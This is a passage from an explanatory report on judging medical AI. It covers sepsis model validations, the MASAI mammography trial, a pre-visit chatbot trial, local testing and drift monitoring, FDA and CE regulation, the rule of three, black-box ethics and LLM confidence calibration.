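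*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first large independent checks of the model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis patients, or 67%. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is supposed to help.

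A standard summary of such results is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan's researchers found 0.63.

Most of the gap came from how Epic defined the outcome. It had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Such a model can score well by using signs that a doctor is already worried. When Singh's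 team discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared. The two sides disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began, but Singh didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a different kind of model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the first version. The largest evaluation, by Wong, Currey and colleagues, covered 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The researchers set the alarm threshold separately for each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

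| Health system | AUC | Alarm score needed to catch 60% | Specificity | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version beat the first in all four systems. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. But the score that triggered an alarm varied so much between systems that copying another hospital's setting would be a mistake. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

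A doctor at one of these hospitals should take an alarm as a reason to look at the patient, since a one in four to one in eight chance of sepsis is high enough to justify a few minutes. She shouldn't take the lack of an alarm as reassurance, because at Michigan 98% of patients without an alarm were free of sepsis, but so were about 96% of all patients in the analysis.

Even these figures may overstate the model's performance, because they are calculated per patient, while staff have to deal with each alarm. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The usual method counts a patient with sepsis as caught if any score in the eight hours before onset was high enough. By that method, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alarms for each true one. When they instead checked every hour whether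 sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alarms rose to 24 for each true one.

Hospitals often mute alarms for a while after the first one to spare staff repeated warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms were silencing later, useful ones. Their paper is a preprint from one health system, and a tuned model would probably do better. When Dutta and colleagues silently ran a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a group of Massachusetts hospitals, the AUC was 0.84 for individual scores over an eight-hour horizon. It was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

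The second version is clearly better than its predecessor at identifying patients with sepsis, but none of these studies was designed to show whether patients live longer. Whether the improvement saves lives depends on how staff respond to warnings that are usually false.

### Mammography screening in the MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening, is much closer to the strongest kind of evidence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

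The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these are tumours that the screening missed, so their rate is a better test of the AI than its agreement with a radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

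The trial doesn't establish that this apparent improvement is real. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. Reports such as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) claim more than this result supports. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but the researchers present those counts only as descriptive data.

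The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In screening, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. It can therefore rise because screening finds more tumours, including some that would never have caused trouble. Earlier results from the trial showed that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, which accounts for most of the rise. But sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to where they began, which suggests that the extra cancers were not mostly harmless. Much longer follow-up and data on deaths would help settle the question.

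Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. A screening programme short of radiologists would have good reason to use the AI even if it made no difference to cancer detection.

MASAI provides good evidence on most of the six questions for a programme like Sweden's. The evidence is weaker for a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because the AI would have a different role and be compared against a different standard. The trial doesn't support removing radiologists altogether, or using the software on a woman who has come in with a lump. The version tested may also be out of date, because the final results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. Nearly all trials that wait for important outcomes will have this problem, because developers have time to change the software before the results appear.

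### The PreA chatbot before specialist visits

PreA, a chatbot that ran on a small OpenAI model, was also tested in a randomized trial, but a favourable result there supports a much narrower claim. It asked patients about their symptoms and history, then wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Tao and colleagues recruited patients in the waiting rooms of two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. The final analysis covered 2,069 patients seeing 111 specialists in 24 fields. One group used PreA alone on a phone, one used it with help from a staff member, and one didn't use it. The developers froze PreA before the trial began, so everyone who used it had the same version.

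Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't. Specialists took about 15 seconds to read each report, so the net saving was just over a minute. Patients who had used PreA alone rated communication with their doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who hadn't. Specialists rated how much the reports helped them coordinate care at 3.69, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports.

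Those control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot's report is more useful than almost no information, which is what doctors in many crowded hospitals would otherwise have. It doesn't show that the report is as good as one from a nurse or a family doctor. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings but is less likely to explain why the consultations were so much shorter.

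None of the main outcomes measured patients' health. A shorter consultation might mean that the doctor got to the point faster or stopped asking questions too soon. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had stopped too soon by comparing their notes, and a classifier could not distinguish the notes on PreA patients from the others. This is weak evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but two sets of notes can look alike even if one contains more missed diagnoses.

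Experts judged that PreA's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases and outright disagreed in under 6%. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. But the specialists had read PreA's report before examining the patients, so their agreement is not an independent check.

A hospital with very short appointments and no referral letters could reasonably try PreA based on this trial. The trial doesn't justify the man at home relying on a similar chatbot, because every patient in it was about to see a specialist who could correct the chatbot's mistakes.

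### Testing a system locally

Both teams that evaluated the tuned sepsis model warn that results vary with setting, and Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to check performance on their own patients. The main difficulty is getting enough cases. Suppose a hospital runs a system silently until 50 patients have turned out to have the condition, and the system flagged 45 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%. A system with a true sensitivity of only 78% would still flag 45 or more of 50 such patients about one time in 40.

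In the earlier example of a man with a 2% risk, an all clear was worth relying on only if sensitivity was at least about 80%. Finding 45 of 50 cases doesn't quite rule out a lower sensitivity. Finding 46 would, because the bottom of the interval rises to about 81%. Finding 450 of 500 gives the same measured sensitivity as 45 of 50, 90%, but narrows the interval to about 87% to 92%.

Collecting 50 sepsis cases can take a long time. It would take about 2,300 visits at MetroHealth, where 2.2% of visits involved sepsis, and about 700 at Oregon, where 7.1% did. Results for smaller groups of patients are even less certain. If ten of the 50 patients were over 80 and the system detected sepsis in eight of them, its sensitivity for that age group could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

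The interval accounts only for chance in who fell ill during the test, not for mistakes in deciding who had the condition. The most common mistake is failing to look for the patients the system missed. Suppose the software flagged 45 true cases and cleared 2,000 people. If the hospital follows up only the people it flagged, it can count the false alarms but can't estimate sensitivity. If staff also review a random 200 of the 2,000 and find one missed case, the best estimate is ten misses in all, for a sensitivity of 82%. But one case in 200 is also compatible with as many as 55 misses, which would lower sensitivity to 45%. For a dangerous condition, the hospital has to review far more of the cleared patients, or wait and find out what happened to them.

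Local testing also lets a hospital choose the threshold at which the AI raises an alarm. The hospital should choose it using one group of patients and measure performance on another, because a threshold chosen to perform well on one group will usually do a little worse on the next.

### Drift, updates and when to stop

A system can pass a local test and then get worse without any change to the software. Researchers call this drift. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists causes including changes in how common a disease is, new treatment guidelines and new laboratory equipment. For imaging software, *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* adds new scanners and new ways of reconstructing the image.

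It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, and this caused no detectable shift. At another, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. One plausible reason is that a doctor's decision to order a test indicates how ill the patient is, so a model that has learned to use this information will become less accurate when ordering habits change.

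The outcomes that would reveal such a decline may not be known for weeks or months, so Subasri and colleagues looked for warning signs that don't depend on them. They compared the pattern of the model's predictions over the latest 14 days with the pattern in its training data. They found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but with the 14-day window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. In a simulation on past records, retraining the model whenever the method detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

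This kind of monitoring shows that something has changed, but somebody still has to find out whether the change is harmful, because a large shift can be harmless and a small one can be dangerous for one group. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, warns that stable average performance can hide drift in vulnerable groups, and recommends periodic retesting on new patients in addition to monitoring. Automatic retraining doesn't fully solve the problem either, because each retrained model is a new, untested version.

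Several changes should lead a hospital to test again before it carries on as usual:

- The developer updates the model, or the hospital retrains it.
- A scanner, laboratory test or record system that supplies its inputs changes.
- The hospital starts using it in another department or for another group of patients.
- New guidelines alter what counts as the condition or when doctors treat it.
- Different staff begin to act on the output, or a new rule mutes some of the alarms.

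The hospital can match the amount of testing to the size of the change. If only the alarm setting changes, it can recalculate its results from scores it has already stored. A new model version needs more testing, and the best approach is to run the new and old versions on the same patients while staff see results from only one. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did something close to this by keeping the first version running silently after the second went live.

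Between these tests, a hospital needs to know how many misses are too many. If it expects 90% sensitivity and confirms about 50 cases per quarter, it should expect about five misses each quarter. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about 1 of every 40 quarters, so ten is a reasonable threshold for suspending the system and investigating. But if sensitivity had fallen to 80%, which would double the expected number of misses, the hospital would reach ten in only 56% of quarters, so it could easily go three months without noticing the change.

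A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at catching a steady decline. It adds up the excess misses from one period to the next, so several slightly bad months in a row can raise an alarm even if no single month would. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reviews methods of this kind for medical imaging, but finds only a few recent reports of monitoring in actual use. Most of the evidence that monitoring works comes from simulations and past data.

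Counting misses is harder when software works alone. If an AI reports normal chest X-rays and no radiologist sees them, the hospital loses the disagreements between radiologist and software that usually expose mistakes. Waiting for staff to report accidents probably won't be enough, since they report few problems with medical devices. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal. The sample has to be large, because even finding no misses in 300 re-read X-rays would be compatible with a miss rate of 1%.

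A hospital should stop using a system at once, without waiting for a quarterly count, if important inputs are found to be missing or in the wrong units, if an update was not tested, or if the system makes a serious miss of a kind that the original tests gave no reason to expect. It should also stop if nobody is responsible any longer for checking the results, because it would then have no way of knowing about the other problems. For smaller problems, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists milder responses, such as recalibrating the system or restricting its use. A sepsis alarm that has become unreliable in intensive care may still be useful in the emergency department.

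It is difficult to stop using an AI if the staff have no other way to do the job. The hospitals in the four-system study couldn't switch off their sepsis alarms to test both versions silently, because they relied on the alarms for patient care. A hospital that wants to be able to suspend an AI has to decide beforehand who can suspend it, and keep enough staff in practice at working without it.

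## What users can find out about a system

Before relying on an AI system, a hospital can run it on its own patients' data and check the results without using them in care. A patient asking a chatbot about a tight chest can't test it that way, and a doctor can't do so alone. They have to rely on what developers, researchers and regulators publish, and on how well the system has worked for them so far.

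### What patients, doctors and buyers can see

| | Patient using a chatbot | Doctor using her hospital's software | Hospital buying software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelling** | Often just a disclaimer | Intended use, if the software shows it | Full instructions for use |
| **Published studies** | Few that match his question and version | The same studies, with the training to read them | The same, plus any unpublished results the developer will share |
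| **Model documentation** | General test results for the underlying model | A summary of data and testing, in some record systems | The summary, plus answers to its own questions |
| **Terms of use** | Can read them but not change them | Rarely sees them | Can negotiate them |
| **Regulatory status** | Public, if the product is a medical device | Public | Public |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later. Both let people connect their medical records to a chatbot, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes ChatGPT Health's disclaimer that it is "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". The disclaimer doesn't give users an error rate for any use.

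A user can look up how OpenAI's models score on HealthBench, the company's public test of realistic medical conversations. Those scores are based on written cases, so they may not show how well a model would answer a user who types only six words.

The doctor may be able to see more. Since the end of 2024, US rules have required developers of certified health record software to describe the predictive tools they supply with it. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists what they must disclose, including the tool's intended use, unsuitable uses, and the data used to train and test it. Doctors must be able to open a plain-language version from inside the record system. The duty covers tools that come as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so it doesn't apply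 to a chatbot that a doctor opens on her phone.

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposes to remove these "model card" requirements completely. Comments closed in February, and the rule change was still only a proposal in late August. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office's reason is that model cards have not been shown to be clinically useful. Even if few doctors read these summaries between patients, they can help the person choosing a hospital's software, who would have to bargain for the same facts if the requirements were removed.

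### What clearance and a CE mark establish

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that 668 of 691 AI devices had taken this route. Only three had gone through premarket approval, the strictest route.

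Users can learn from a device's 510(k) clearance that the developer committed to a stated intended use and that FDA staff accepted the comparison with an older product. But the 510(k) route doesn't require independent clinical evidence for each new device, and the older product may have had little testing itself, so a cleared device may never have been shown to improve anyone's health. Clearance also doesn't establish that the device works at a particular hospital or for a use not on its label.

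A CE mark on a product sold in Europe is the manufacturer's declaration that it meets European requirements. An outside body has to check the evidence for riskier devices first, while manufacturers certify the least risky devices themselves. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) identified 26 AI products for analysing tissue images on the European and British markets, 24 of which were self-certified. Current European device law requires clinical evidence and continued monitoring, but *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public can't see what developers file. A hospital buyer who sees the mark knows that a file exists but has to ask the developer for its contents.

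### Software that doesn't need clearance

Some medical software needs no clearance at all. Congress excluded certain decision support tools from the definition of a device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains how the agency reads the law. Software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
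2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Time matters for the fourth criterion because a doctor in a hurry can't review much. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, even though the software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. If the same software predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device, as it does software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm.

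The FDA is lenient towards software that gives a single answer only where one recommendation is "clinically appropriate". It hasn't explained how developers should judge that, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that in the same month the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

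Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said at a March town hall that software built on an LLM can also qualify for the exclusion, provided it lets the professional review the basis for its advice (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A doctor may therefore be using a lawful diagnostic assistant that the FDA has never examined.

For such tools, the guidance recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations are not legal duties, but they make a good list of questions for a doctor to ask whoever bought her software.

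### Where general-purpose chatbots fall

The exclusion covers only software for professionals. In the FDA's view, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. That seems to include a chatbot that tells a man his chest pain is probably not an emergency.

Whether the FDA regulates a product depends largely on what the company says it is for. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in January that companies whose software is "simply providing information" don't need FDA regulation. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won't face oversight* adds that this holds as long as they don't market it as medical-grade. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a disclaimer can't settle what a product is for, since OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. This is persuasive because a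 company that connects its product to medical records can foresee the questions it will get. But the issue is unsettled, so it is safest for someone with chest pain to assume that no regulator has tested a general chatbot's advice about it.

In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that writes new text or makes new images. One idea in its discussion paper is to assess these devices a little as medical schools assess doctors, first with benchmarks and then in clinical settings. Tests might cover whether a device recognises urgent cases and explains its uncertainty, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. The FDA would assess the finished product that people use and not the general model underneath it, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* explains.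 That would suit a purpose-built symptom checker better than a chatbot whose maker says it isn't a medical product. The paper imposes no requirements. By November the agency had received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Some state governments also restrict what health chatbots may do or which professional titles they may use, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026).

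### How much evidence is public

Several teams have measured how much outsiders can find out about medical AI on the market. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries of devices and searched for related papers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the devices authorized in 2024. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials. Antonissen and colleagues searched for papers on European radiology products.

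| Review | Products | What the public could find |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA devices, to July 2023 | Sensitivity for 24%; a peer-reviewed paper for 39% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168 FDA devices, 2024 | Complete sensitivity and specificity for under 20%; patients' race or ethnicity for 15.5% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 FDA devices, to December 2025 | A registered trial for 2.5%; a trial of patient outcomes for 0.2% |
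| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 CE-marked radiology products, March 2023 | A peer-reviewed paper for 66%; evidence beyond accuracy for 31% |

The 24% figure makes the gap look somewhat worse than it is, because the FDA's list includes scanners and programs that measure organs, for which sensitivity may not be a sensible measure. It is harder to excuse that the summaries of 368 devices gave no sample size and those of 660 gave no demographic details about the people in the tests. A doctor with mostly elderly patients couldn't use those 660 summaries to check whether the tests covered similar people.

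The 0.2% figure, which is three devices, is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages and didn't systematically search for unregistered studies. They count 12 devices with a peer-reviewed paper, whereas Lin and colleagues, who searched by product and manufacturer, found papers for 272 devices on a much shorter list. Still, the number of devices with evidence about patient outcomes would have to be many times higher than three for such evidence to be common.

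More AI products for radiology in Europe now have published papers. Only 36 of the 100 products reviewed in 2020 had one. Among the 85 products that a later review also covered, the share rose from 39% to 81%. But fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the company selling the product, and most still measured accuracy rather than any effect on decisions, patients or costs.

### What people believe about chatbots

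People who can't find good evidence about a system tend to rely on their impressions, some of which are mistaken. An LLM composes a new answer each time from patterns in its training text, sometimes with the help of a web search. Its answers to the same question can differ depending on the wording, and sometimes by chance. Someone who thinks of it as a medical encyclopedia will expect it to repeat the good answer it gave him last month.

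People also overestimate how often a model's answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed participants a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants' estimates were too high, and longer explanations raised them further, even when the answers were no more accurate.

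Being good at one task is a weaker sign of being good at another in a chatbot than in a person. A colleague who can explain a rare disease can surely add up a drug dose, but an LLM that explains the disease well can still get the dose wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting, from one of a model's answers, how it would do on another question. Where mistakes did more harm, more capable models sometimes did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because the models' successes had made people too confident about how they would do on other questions.

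Users may also be wrong about who has checked a product. An FDA advisory committee noted that people who use mental health apps may not know the difference between a regulated device and a general wellness product, according to Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In*.

### Why personal experience is weak evidence

Suppose the man has asked a chatbot 30 health questions and never caught it in a mistake. If its error rate is *p* and the questions are independent and comparable, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with his experience is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

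(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Lijo's figures for testing rare disasters follow from it. After 30 correct answers and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. A chatbot that gets one answer in 20 wrong would still answer all 30 questions correctly about one time in five. To show that the error rate is below 1%, he would need about 300 correct answers and no errors. At one question a month that would take 25 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

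Even this assumes that he would notice every mistake. If a chatbot wrongly tells him that a mole is harmless, he may not find out for years, and if it wrongly sends him to a doctor, he may just feel relieved when the doctor finds nothing wrong. If he would notice only half of its errors, thirty apparently good answers are compatible with an error rate of about 19%. If he would notice only one in ten, he can conclude almost nothing from those answers, because they are compatible with an error rate of 95%.

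Easy questions make the record look better too. If 27 of his 30 questions were about things like the meaning of a word in a lab report, and three were about whether to seek urgent care, he has only three observations relevant to high-stakes decisions. Three correct answers out of three are compatible with an error rate as high as 63%.

A record of correct answers is even less informative when emergencies are rare. If all 30 questions were about symptoms with a 2% chance of being an emergency, a program that always replied "probably not an emergency", without reading the question, would have a 55% chance of being right all 30 times. Users therefore can't tell from a perfect record whether a system is good or useless until some emergencies have come up, and by then someone may have stayed at home during an emergency because of a wrong answer.

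The doctor can learn more about the system, because she may see 300 cases in a few weeks. But she often doesn't find out what happened to the patients she sent home, especially if they later went to another hospital. Users learn more from bad experiences than from good ones, because one invented drug or one missed heart attack in 30 uses shows that the system can make that mistake.

### Whether reliance requires understanding

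Even an expert may be unable to explain why a modern AI system gave a particular answer. Some philosophers and ethicists think this alone makes it wrong to rely on such a system for serious decisions, while others think good results are enough to justify it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) takes the second view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They had good reason to prescribe both because patients got better. Many treatments that had convincing explanations turned out not to work. London argues that if an opaque system has been shown to be more accurate than one doctors can understand, choosing the less accurate one for the sake of an explanation would harm patients.

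Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it reliably produces correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from formal testing, expert knowledge, the system's record of success and failure, and checks that small changes in the input don't greatly change the output. They add that a good reason to believe a result isn't enough reason to act on it, because the right action also depends on what the patient values.

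Critics reply that opacity hides failures that accuracy scores don't reveal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers caught the problem because they could read that model's rules, and they worried that a more accurate neural network, whose workings they couldn't read, had learned the same thing.

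London's side can answer that the test didn't fit the intended use, because it measured deaths among patients who got the usual care, not among patients sent home on the model's advice. A trial of the actual use would have exposed the error, but only by harming patients with asthma, whereas reading the rule harmed no one. Understanding is valuable here as an easy way to find faults before anyone gets hurt, but that doesn't mean nobody may rely on a system without it.

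Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, raise a separate objection about consent. They argue that a doctor who can't say why the software recommends a treatment can't give her patient what he needs to make his own choice. A doctor can't fully explain how lithium works either, but she can tell a patient how often it works, for whom, and what the side effects are. She could do the same for an opaque AI system if she had the figures. But she couldn't tell him which facts about him led to the recommendation, and he may need to know that if one of those facts is wrong or if he weighs it differently.

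London, and Durán and Jongsma, seem right in principle, but their argument applies to few products now on sale. Lithium became an accepted treatment through trials that measured patients' health, and a lithium tablet doesn't change with a software update. Users of an opaque system without public evidence have neither an explanation nor a demonstrated record. Under the FDA's fourth criterion, software whose reasoning a doctor can review may skip the agency's examination altogether. This is odd, because reasoning that a doctor can follow may still be wrong, and the stated reason may not be what produced the answer.

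### When to rely on an institution's checks

Doctors can't be expected to validate software themselves, just as they don't repeat drug trials before they prescribe. A doctor can reasonably rely on a hospital's checks when they involved work she couldn't do herself and covered the use she has in mind.

Many hospitals use predictive models without having checked their accuracy on local data, so doctors can't assume that their own hospital has done so. In a 2023 national survey analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

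A user can ask the hospital exactly what it approved the software for, how many of its own patients it tested the software on and how many of them had the condition, who monitors the software now, and whether that person can switch it off. The first question matters most with general chatbots. A hospital may have approved one only because it keeps patient data private, or only for drafting letters, and neither approval is evidence that it can suggest a diagnosis.

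A hospital's answers deserve less weight if it stood to save a lot of money by reaching them, or if the only test results came from the seller. A small hospital with too few cases to run its own test can reasonably rely on a larger hospital's results, as long as the patients, the software version and the way staff use it are similar. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that health systems keep lists of vetted AI tools, as they do for drugs, and track how each one performs.

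People who consult an AI at home usually get answers that no institution has vouched for. If their clinic's website offers a symptom checker, they can ask whether the clinic tested it on people deciding whether to go to hospital, and what it missed. If the clinic did test it and can say what it missed, they have a better reason to rely on the checker than 30 good answers from a chatbot could give them, but a link on the clinic's website isn't enough by itself.

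## Judging whether a single answer is right

A clinic that has tested its symptom checker can say how often the checker is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. In the invented counts for people at home, 865 people got the answer "probably not an emergency", and 10 of them were having one. The man with the tight chest can't judge from that answer whether he might be one of the 10, because all 865 people got the same wording. He needs something else that tends to differ between right and wrong answers.

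Someone judging an AI's answer could consider how confident the AI sounds, how it explains the answer and what sources it cites. They could also ask again, try a different AI model, or get an independent check. Each of these tests helps only if right answers pass it more often than wrong ones.

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. It then sounds sure 940 times, and 855 of those answers (91%) are right. Its confident tone has raised the probability that an answer is right by only one percentage point. If it sounded sure in just 30% of its wrong answers, the figure would be 96.6%. The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one:

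odds after the signal = odds before × (share of right answers with the signal ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Most users have a rough idea of how often right answers sound sure, because they have seen plenty that do. They rarely know how often wrong answers sound sure, because measuring that requires a collection of answers known to be wrong.

### Stated confidence

Some medical software calculates a probability for each possible diagnosis and can display it. LLMs instead produce text piece by piece, using probabilities for what comes next, and they can word an answer confidently even when those probabilities leave a lot of doubt, as *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* explains. If the man asks a chatbot how sure it is and it replies "90%", it generated that number in the same way.

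An AI's stated confidence is informative only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong, a property researchers call discrimination. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tests ways of improving the calibration of AI models that answer questions about medical images. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard questions that require several steps of clinical reasoning, none of the methods made stated confidence better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

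*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined answers written for patients and also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the models' ratings of their own certainty and their accuracy was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of one class of errors. The rate was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok.

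An AI's confidence score may be least informative when people disagree with the AI, which is when they need it most. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. An AI that answered carbon reported 93% confidence, while one that correctly answered nitrogen reported 87%. Across the tournaments, when humans and AI disagreed, choosing between answers by the AI's confidence did little better than chance. One likely reason is that easy questions, which everybody gets right, make confidence look more informative than it is on hard ones.

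Results on trivia questions may not hold for medicine, and both of these studies used models that their developers have since replaced. Newer models may be better calibrated. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the research, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, and that in those that did, models were often overconfident when wrong. A doctor whose software shows "90%" should therefore ask how often answers with that label turn out to be right, for this version and this kind of case. If her hospital has those figures, the label can be useful, as the "confident" and "unsure" labels were in the earlier example with 200 patients.

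### Explanations

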